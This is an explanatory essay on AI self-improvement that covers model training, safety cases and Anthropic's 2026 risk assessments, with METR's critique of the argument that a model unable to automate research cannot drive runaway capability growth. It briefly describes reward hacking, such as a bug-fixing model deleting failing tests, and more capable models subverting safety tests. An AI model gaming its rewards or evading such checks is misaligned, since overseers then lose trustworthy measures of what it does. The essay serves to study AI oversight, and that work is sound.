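# Narrow routes to AI self-improvement and the argument from inability to automate research

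## How language models are improved, and what a safety case is

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make those systems, or later ones, more capable. In its extreme form, each generation of machines designs a better one, and humans lose control of the progress. Developers sometimes argue that a particular model poses no such danger because it cannot automate AI research. Automating research would require the general ability to choose questions, design and run studies, and judge what the results mean without a ready-made score. A model can also raise its own capability, or a later model's, through a specific skill, such as writing training examples or speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. Such narrow routes usually have a score that a machine can compute.

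### From raw text to a working agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training means changing the weights. The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide one of the fullest open records in *Olmo 3*, having released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their larger model has 32 billion weights and is small compared with the leading commercial models, so its figures illustrate the kind of work involved but are a poor guide to the scale of that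 work at the leading companies.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The larger Olmo model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by two runs of 100 billion tokens each on material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team then merged the two resulting models. This short second phase raised the average score on the team's mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 69.7. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up phases. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading commercial system.

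People supply the text at this stage, most of it without knowing, and engineers write the programs that collect and filter it. A model can do some of the filtering, and it can also write new text. To train Olmo 3 to handle long documents, Ettinger and colleagues used OLMo 2, the previous generation, to write exercises that draw on many passages at once. A simple statistical program picked out the important terms in each section of a document and passed short snippets to OLMo 2, which wrote questions, quizzes and summaries from them without having to read the whole document. Adding these exercises to natural documents improved scores on a long-document benchmark. This makes Olmo 3 a successor of OLMo 2, meaning a later model whose training used data, rewards, environments or code that an earlier model produced.

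Suppose a team wants a model that fixes software bugs. After pretraining, the model has seen a great deal of code, but if someone gives it a bug report, it may write more of the report, because it has only been trained to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer a bug report with an edit. Engineers assemble pairs of a request and a good response, in this case a bug report and the edit that fixed the bug, and train the model to reproduce the response.

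People once wrote many of these responses by hand. For Olmo 3, other models wrote most of the reasoning in about 2.25 million examples. For Python problems, the team generated up to 16 solutions per problem with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept the ones that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team itself chose the sources of the problems and designed the filtering.

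Many requests have no single right response, so developers use preferences to train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers, people rank alternative responses and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on ranked pairs of responses. Models can also supply these pairs. Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a strong model with deliberately worse ones, and training on these pairs raised Olmo's scores at a point where imitating the strong answers alone had begun to lower them.

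A program can check a bug fix more easily than a chat reply, which allows reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the subject's terms belong to this stage. The training environment is a task setting with states, tools and a scorer. For the bug-fixing model, it is a copy of a software project with a known bug, with tools to open files, edit them and run code. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first look at the bug report to the final edit. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output is correct. Here, it runs the project's unit tests at the end of the rollout, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The reward function turns the outcome into a number, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Usage varies a little, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "verifier" only for checkers with a guarantee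 of soundness and calls the others judges.

The reward then has to change the weights. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same bug, and the training program computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, and the program makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. The team therefore needs a steady supply of bugs that the model fixes only some of the time, and must change the supply as the model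 improves.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The bug-fixing model might delete the failing test, or write code that only returns the values the tests check for. The score can also stop reflecting the designers' purpose without any obvious trick. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few chips, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

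People supply the broken projects, the tests, the reward function and the software that manages thousands of rollouts. All of these are text or code, so a model could write any of them. How much reinforcement learning improves a model depends on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the larger Olmo model scored 75.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 81.9 after preference tuning and 83.5 after reinforcement learning. Extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1 but left the programming score unchanged.

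A good model may be too expensive to run for every customer. Distillation trains a cheaper model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is either another model or a more expensive procedure. By definition, a model supplies the answers, while people supply the questions and decide which answers to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. It adds that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs a teacher that already exists. This limit holds most clearly when the teacher is a finished model. When the teacher is a procedure, such as having the bug-fixing model make a hundred attempts and keeping the ones that pass, the student may do better in one attempt than that model did in one.

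To deploy a model, developers put it inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The model's weights stay fixed. The scaffold lets the bug-fixer search a project, run the tests, read the error messages, keep notes and try again. Engineers usually write the scaffold but, as Chen and colleagues point out, it can be inspected and edited from outside, including by the agent that runs in it, so a model can change this part of itself without a training run.

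Every stage depends on code that determines how much work the chips get done. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A faster kernel barely changes the model's answers, but it lets the same chips process more training text or more rollouts in a day. Engineering at this level and just above it can produce large gains. The Olmo team increased fine-tuning throughput eightfold by moving to a different training codebase, and made reinforcement learning four times as fast through a set of improvements to that stage. People did that engineering, but speed is easy to measure, and a model that writes good code could attempt it.

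### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Six industries in the United Kingdom use the method, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how it might apply to advanced AI. The developer argues that the chance of catastrophe during a limited period, the deployment window, is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. An evaluator, perhaps a regulator, assesses the case. It covers the models and the ordinary software and people around them. Use inside the company counts as deployment, and Clymer and colleagues give automating machine-learning research as an example.

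"No catastrophe" is too vague to argue for, so the developer first breaks it into concrete outcomes to rule out. One might be that the bug-fixing model copies its own weights to an outside server. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories:

- Inability: the model could not do it in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored machine with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the model might manage it on an open machine, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it where it actually runs.
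- Trustworthiness: the model could get past the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend and would not try.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in the order given as models become stronger. Inability comes first because it is the simplest argument to make about a weak model, and it doesn't depend on the model's motives.

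An inability argument takes several steps to establish. A red team, whose job is to look for ways to cause the harm, lists the strategies that a user or the model might follow. The team then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test than the strategies themselves. These tasks must be chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Developers fine-tune the model on the tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and it must still fail. They also have to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for.

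Clymer and colleagues single out the last requirement as hard to justify, because a red team can't think of everything and is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a given task. A developer might answer that scaffolds will improve too little to matter, or promise to monitor their progress and reassess. Clymer and colleagues proposed the framework in early 2024, and they gave none of their sample arguments the top rating on all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

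When the harm is runaway improvement, an inability argument often includes an extra step. Tests may support the claim that a model cannot automate AI research. The linking premise is the step from that claim to the conclusion that matters for safety, that the model cannot drive rapid growth in its own or its successors' capability.

### Recursive self-improvement

The worry dates to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Although Good saw a danger in this, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building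 such a machine early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance at some task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a strict mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. By the time Yampolskiy surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), there were enough kinds of self-improving software to need a classification.

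Self-improvement still has no agreed definition, and Cunningham and colleagues find that people use the term "often inconsistently". The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. A much stricter one requires the technology to have fully automated that process, and others require feedback or acceleration without full automation. Chen and colleagues, who sorted 1,250 recent papers, base their distinction on the evaluator instead. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside standard, as when the bug-fixer trains on tests it cannot change. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the standard, or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

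*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automatic scorers and data centres. The definition does not require a single program that rewrites itself. The loop is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI involvement in research is not by itself evidence of such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth in AI capability that speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. On that definition Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, since each improvement could still be harder than the last, even for a machine able to design better machines.

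## The argument that a model unable to automate research cannot run away

Developers rarely write out the whole argument that a model is safe from runaway improvement. In premises, it goes like this:

1. The model cannot automate AI research.
2. Only a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid growth in its own or its successors' capability. This is the linking premise.
3. Without such growth, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, stays within what existing safeguards can handle.

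If all three claims are true, the safeguards are good enough for now, whatever the model's goals are. Developers publish by far the most evidence for the claim that the model cannot automate research. They test the model on research and engineering tasks and ask the staff who work with it whether it could do a researcher's job.

The evidence for the claim about safeguards consists of monitoring, security and tests for dangerous goals, and it goes out of date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has acknowledged that it designed these tests for models at today's level, and that more capable models may be better at subverting them. A sudden jump in capability could therefore leave a company with safeguards built for a weaker model.

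The linking premise, that a model unable to automate research cannot run away, usually comes with no evidence. This may be because it sounds almost like a definition, since research improves models and a model that can't do research would seem unable to improve them. But a model that can't automate research could still make its successor more capable by a narrow route. The premise fails only if such routes produce rapid growth, which is a much stronger condition than producing some improvement.

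### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

The argument appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The report was the first under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its section on automated research and development focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

Anthropic described three dangers. A country or group might use automated research to get far ahead of everyone else. Models with dangerous goals might do much of the research and turn new technology against people. AI might also speed up AI progress so much that a wide range of other risks arrives at once. The first danger does not require a misaligned model, so an argument about safeguards against misalignment would not cover all three.

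The company judged that Opus 4.6 was not able, or very close to being able, to fully automate research and development in key fields. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for the others. It called this inability "sufficient to consider the risks from this threat model low", so it did not discuss the model's usage and behaviour separately in that section. It rated the risk "very low" overall.

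In the same section, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic effects are at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research. The linking premise is the converse, that catastrophe is implausible without such automation, and Anthropic gave no separate argument for it.

The evidence consisted of three sets of task tests, a staff survey and an estimate of the pace of progress:

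- On the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software engineering problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45.
- In one internal suite, the model had to improve the performance of machine-learning code and train small models. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks.
- A second internal suite used scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic staff had worked on. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher or engineer. The model scored 0.613.
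- Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, with more than 50% probability, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so.
- To look for acceleration, Anthropic estimated how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. Its best estimate was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

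Neither internal suite still gave a reason to think the model incapable, so the argument depended mostly on the survey. Staff reported that the model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They said it had "raw power" but lacked taste and did not revise its plans well when it learned something new. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

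All of these weaknesses concern general research ability. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers and engineers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria. Narrow routes consist largely of such tasks. One of them is improving machine-learning code, at which the model had nearly reached the top score. The evidence therefore supports the inability claim quite well, but it also gives some reason to doubt the linking premise. Only the estimate of the pace of progress could reflect gains from any source, and Anthropic said it had low confidence in that estimate.

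### METR's objections

METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. Much of its criticism is about the survey. The lowest answer available for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous result was therefore compatible with a large risk. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

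The result was also not unanimous at first, because five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any influence could only have lowered the total.

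One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR counted this as a significant issue because Anthropic had presented the missing answer as a "no". METR removed the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Staff also knew from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead them to understate the model's capabilities. Its own randomised trials on AI and developer productivity had already made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful that respondents could estimate the best performance someone could get from a model they had not used for long.

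A larger survey with better questions would fix most of this, but METR's other main objection would remain because it concerns the linking premise. METR argued that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Its example was a company in which AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction. If choosing the direction takes a tenth of a project's time and the rest became almost instantaneous, projects would finish nearly ten times as fast. The real gain would be smaller because experiments have to wait for chips, but it could still be very large, even if the company had correctly reported that its model could not replace its researchers.

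In METR's example, the model still does most of the research. Narrow routes do not require even that, so they widen the gap in the argument. METR's example does not settle how much acceleration this could produce.

METR also assessed five of Anthropic's claims individually. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk was very low. It also agreed that the same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices, and that Anthropic would need a fuller report if it became less confident. METR marked itself "Uncertain" on the claim that inability to automate research was sufficient to consider the risk low. This was partly because METR wanted Anthropic to argue that AI research is a good early proxy for dangerous research in areas such as weapons or cybersecurity, though METR thought it probably was.

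METR agreed with the overall conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had also privately shared details of how staff used the model, examples of its mistakes and results on an index of general capability. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk but were not enough on their own.

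Months of public use are good evidence against full automation, since outsiders would probably notice a model that had taken over a scientific field. They are weaker evidence about narrow routes, because better training data and faster kernels inside an AI company could go unnoticed for a long time, or outsiders might see only that the next model was better than they had expected. METR recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. That measure would reflect a gain whether a person or a model had produced it.

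The review was not fully independent, because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. METR has said it wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

### Stronger models and less confidence

Before METR's review, Anthropic had already begun to find it hard to establish that its models could not automate research. In a February 2026 note on Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for entry-level research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April, reports that the company was less confident in its judgement about automated research than it had been for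 any earlier model.

The same notes include a useful argument on Anthropic's side, that making researchers about four times as productive would not double the pace of AI progress because extra effort brings diminishing returns. If so, AI could help researchers a great deal while speeding up progress only modestly. This is probably the best empirical support for the linking premise. Opus 4.6 had already made staff feel about twice as productive without an obvious change in the trend. This support is thin, though, because both the productivity figures and the trend estimates come from Anthropic.

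In June, Anthropic still rated Claude Mythos 5, then the most capable model it had trained, well below its human engineers. Its second Risk Report, published in August, covered events up to 15 July. According to the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report included an internal system called Model 2 that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release.

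By this point, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate weaker models from stronger ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, noted that the company kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction. The February report's summary table had put it at "very low".

Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic believed that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

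Anthropic replaced the saturated tests with CoBench, a set of problems that its staff had met and solved in their own work. A model has to diagnose the root cause of each problem, and the set excludes those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to substitute fully for its research staff would score about 85%.

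CoBench is closer to real research than most benchmarks, and models have not yet reached its maximum score. But every problem in it has a known answer, so it tests diagnosis more than choosing what to study. It also measures how close a model is to replacing staff, and a model could score poorly on it while producing excellent training data.

Anthropic also tracks the growth of model capabilities with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Mowshowitz says the Opus models were on the line that Anthropic had extrapolated from earlier models, while Mythos was several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes that AI help did not cause the jump. Mowshowitz accepts that current models cannot replace the company's researchers, but he finds it hard to reconcile the progress he sees with a chart implying that AI has not substantially accelerated that progress. On his reading of the report,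 a substantial number of engineers were beginning to think that the models might be able to replace junior employees within several months.

In September, Anthropic again assessed the risk from automated AI research as low in the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1. It described the model as well below its human researchers and engineers, and said the model's ability to accelerate internal research was in line with current trends. METR's test findings were consistent with this.

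The comparison with current trends improves the argument. If Anthropic can measure acceleration directly, it doesn't have to infer from the lack of full automation that growth isn't rapid. But the recent trend already includes whatever earlier Claude models contributed, so progress that matches the trend doesn't mean that AI contributes little.

### Thresholds for ability and for outcome

Anthropic can also answer the objection about narrow routes by pointing out that its policy does not depend on the linking premise alone. A company can set an ability threshold, based on what a model can do, such as replacing a researcher. It can also set an outcome threshold, based on how fast AI progresses, such as two years' worth of progress in one year. An outcome threshold can count gains from any route. A model that fails every test of research ability would still cross this one if the training data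 and kernels it produced doubled the pace of progress.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, uses both a test of ability and a test of the rate of progress. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic compares this rate with the one it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions.

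The earlier wording spoke of compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. As Anthropic explained in its notes on version 3.1, some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. The company meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities, which is a much higher bar. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

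- normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power
- two years of progress in one year: 9 × 9 = 81 times

If a model discovered kernels that doubled the work each chip did, on top of a normal year's progress, effective computing power would grow 18-fold that year, which would normally take about 1.3 years. This would be an impressive result for a narrow route, but far below the threshold of 81-fold growth. To reach the threshold, narrow routes would have to contribute a factor of nine beyond normal progress in a single year, and do so again the next year to sustain the pace. Counting every route toward the threshold therefore doesn't mean that every gain would cross it.

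Anthropic regards the doubling as only a potential early warning. Its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, described the most acute danger as effective computing power growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the ninefold annual growth in the policy's example, that increase would take roughly three to ten years.

The outcome threshold also may not cover some narrow gains, because it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering. Anthropic contrasts this with causes such as more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Kernels written by a model would seem to count as automated engineering. Training data is less clear, because if a model generates billions of examples that people would never have written, the company might call this either automated research or a new use of computing power.

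The jump with Mythos shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Progress was faster than the trend, and Anthropic decided that AI had not caused it. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders have little to check the decision against. A threshold without the clause would avoid this problem, but a company could cross it simply by buying many more chips.

The other weakness is timing. A company can test a model's abilities before putting it to work, but it can't observe a change in the pace of progress until the change has begun, so it would have to forecast the change correctly to know sooner. Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it observes. But to forecast acceleration, a company needs some account of which abilities produce it, and if it considers only the replacement of researchers, it is relying on the linking premise again.

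The February Risk Report partly has this problem. Anthropic's recommended threshold for the industry already included models that could "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The company concluded that its own models did not meet this threshold, based mostly on evidence that they could not replace an entry-level researcher.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mix the two kinds of threshold. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "Critical" level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. A model could reach that level by being a superhuman research scientist, which is an ability, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months, which is an outcome. The lower "High" level applied when a model helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher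 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level measures effects on researchers, so it doesn't clearly cover better training data that goes straight into the next model.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set separate levels for automating AI research and for accelerating AI development. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It would reach the second if it made AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically, which it could do by writing training data or kernels.

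## What makes a route narrow

A route to greater capability is narrow if a model can follow it without general research ability. In practice, the route has to meet three conditions:

- Someone else has set the objective, so the model does not have to decide what is worth improving.
- A machine scores progress, so nobody has to interpret the results.
- The procedure already exists, so the model follows a recipe and does not have to devise one.

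Suppose the bug-fixing model writes several fixes for each bug, tests them, and saves those that pass as training data for the next version. This process meets all three conditions. A researcher leading the same project would also ask whether bug fixing was still the right thing to train, whether passing the tests still meant that the program worked, and what to try if the scores stopped rising.

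Setting objectives involves more than one ability. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed research direction from coming up with one, which includes noticing that an old question is no longer worth answering. SoundnessBench tests judgement using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals. No comparable benchmark tests whether a model notices that an objective is no longer worth pursuing. In a narrow loop, this problem may go unnoticed because the score can keep rising after the target has stopped mattering.

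Automatic scores vary in reliability. A survey by Chen and colleagues ranks proof checkers highest, because they accept only valid proofs. Running code against tests comes next, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, followed by learned judges, such as reward models, and then the model's own confidence. Self-improvement has worked best where scores are most reliable, although the survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment it describes, models from three providers criticised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. The scoring condition is therefore a matter of degree, met fully by a proof checker and barely by a model grading its own essay.

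The procedure of training a model on its own successful attempts dates from 2022, and a model could follow it without knowing why it works. Research ability matters more when the procedure fails, because someone then has to think of possible explanations and design an experiment to distinguish between them.

### Narrow skills, narrow gains and help for researchers

A narrow skill can produce a broad gain. Writing fast kernels is specialised, for example, but a faster kernel speeds up training on every subject. A gain is narrow if it appears only on a particular benchmark or in one aspect of a task. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. Most of the gain was in fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improved less consistently.

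Help for human researchers is different because it reaches the next model through people who decide what to do with it. This was true of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff estimated had roughly doubled their productivity. In contrast, a model can write a million checked problems for its successor without a person having to act on each one.

A staff survey can show whether a model helps researchers, and a benchmark can show a gain after it has happened. But to find out whether a model has a narrow skill that matters, a developer would have to let it write training data or code, train a successor with the result, and measure how much better the successor is.

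### Four hard cases

Speeding up a kernel against a fixed test is about as narrow as a route can be. The developer names the operation, the model tries variations, and a program times each one and checks its outputs against the old kernel's. The task becomes less narrow if the model replaces an exact calculation with a faster approximation, because the outputs no longer match and someone has to decide whether a model trained with the new kernel is good enough.

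An automated search might also find an algorithm that is useful across the field. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores each version. Chen and colleagues report that its discoveries included faster matrix-multiplication kernels and better scheduling for Google's data centres. A person who found these could publish them as research, but the route is still narrow because people chose the targets, a machine scored the attempts and the search procedure was known in advance.

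If this case counts as narrow, then narrow routes can cover more of AI research as people turn more research goals into automatic scores. Another system in the survey, POISE, searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models, which is close to the centre of what AI researchers do. A developer could truthfully report that its model cannot choose or interpret research while the model finds better training algorithms by trial and error.

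Debugging a failed training run can be routine or can require research. Many failures are familiar, such as the training program running out of memory, or a learning rate so high that the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, shoots up. A model can try the usual remedies and check whether the run recovers. Other failures cast doubt on the score itself, as in the run Verma described, where the reward rose while accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues also cite the researcher Lin, who found that a model's success rate on programming problems could rise and then collapse within one run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward came from a genuine check of the code, and standard methods for limiting changes to the weights did not prevent the collapse. Finding the cause would be research. There is early evidence that agents can do some of this work. One agent that ran a whole post-training job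 reportedly noticed that its own development score had become misleading.

Writing a training environment for a field the model does not know is the hardest of the four to classify. The environment contains a scorer, but the model needs a way to tell whether it rewards the right thing. If a trusted test for the field exists, developers can train a student model in the environment and see whether its test results improve. Fields such as negotiation or architecture may have no such test, so the environment's author has to know what good work looks like.

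### Is setting up training environments one skill?

People who follow AI training disagree about how much expertise a model needs to create training problems, and the answer affects how far one narrow route could reach. The optimistic argument is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To find the two prime factors of 8,633, most people would have to try many numbers, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. On this view, a model needs enough expertise to pose a problem and check an answer, but it doesn't yet need to be able to solve the problem.

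Students working through a textbook often notice something confusing that they can't work out. A model in the same position could turn the confusion into an exercise with a checkable answer and train on it until it succeeds. It would then understand the subject well enough to notice a harder point of confusion and could repeat the process, perhaps indefinitely. On this view, deciding what to learn next is a general skill that adapts to each subject as understanding grows.

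If this works, automating the routine parts of training could make up for abilities that current models lack, such as learning continually from experience or learning from few examples. Models could do laboriously, one exercise at a time, what a better learning algorithm would do more elegantly and far more cheaply, and companies can run many copies of these models. The tedium of the work supports the argument, since tedious work is usually routine enough to automate.

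Sceptics grant that writing an environment is a narrow skill for someone who already knows the field. They doubt that a model can do it without knowing the field's particulars, except in the few fields where a simple measure captures success. They also think that choosing the right lesson from an experience is a different skill in medicine than in chip design. In debugging, they accept that the ability to spot an unstable run carries over between projects. But they argue that noticing when a student has learned to exploit a quirk of its environment, and will fail in real use, requires knowing what real use looks like. They think much depends on whether anyone can build a curriculum for a field in which neither the model nor its developers have significant experience.

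They also argue that the first model to acquire a skill by posing and solving its own exercises would need a great deal of computing power, especially if models continue to need many more examples than people do. A later model could learn the skill from the first using less computing power, or hand the relevant tasks over to it. Capability could still grow very fast in this scenario, but across many specialised models. Each leading model might be able to learn any one skill its developers chose, but not all of them.

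The experiments so far support the optimists in mathematics and programming. In R-Zero, which Chen and colleagues describe, one copy of a model learns to pose problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, starting with no human-written tasks. Such methods work very well where a program can check the answers, but they tend to break down without careful control of which examples enter training and what keeps the reward accurate. For example, the copy that poses problems may settle on a small range that earns the reward, leaving the other copy little to learn.

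A model may also fail to learn from a task even when its solutions are easier to check than to find. Chen and colleagues cite a negative result on procedures that a model can carry out but cannot internalize by training on written examples. More exercises of the same sort would not help in such a case.

For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument outside fields with good automatic checks. That is only limited reassurance, because much of the engineering that goes into building AI is programming that machines can score, and AI developers know this work well. A model could pose problems that make its successor a better AI engineer even if the method does not transfer to medicine or law.

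### Repeated and recursive improvement

A narrow route can involve many rounds of improvement without becoming recursive. Repeating the same procedure can make a system better at a task, but the improvement is recursive only if the system also gets better at improving itself. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in their preprint, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, that repeated optimisation alone is not enough to establish recursive improvement. They conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has shown reliable acceleration.

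A made-up example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a model starts at 100 on some scale of capability and gains 10 points in the first round:

- If every round adds another 10 points, the model reaches 300 after 20 rounds.
- If every round adds 10% of the current level, because a better model is a better improver, it reaches about 673.
- If the model becomes 10% better at improving each round but further gains become 20% harder to find, it reaches about 199 and never passes 220.

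Both the second and third models become better at improving, but only the second accelerates. Evidence of recursion is therefore not enough to show that growth will run away.

The existence of a self-improvement loop is even weaker evidence. With enough computing power, programmers in the 1970s could have written a program that made random changes to other programs, or to itself, and kept the versions that scored better. Most current self-improving agents also use a fixed improvement procedure and vary only what they apply it to, a limitation that Chen and colleagues credit Liu and van der Schaar with pointing out in 2025. Companies can repeat a training process for years with the same limitation. One analysis of repeated preference training found that models could keep learned behaviours while the process accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next round better.

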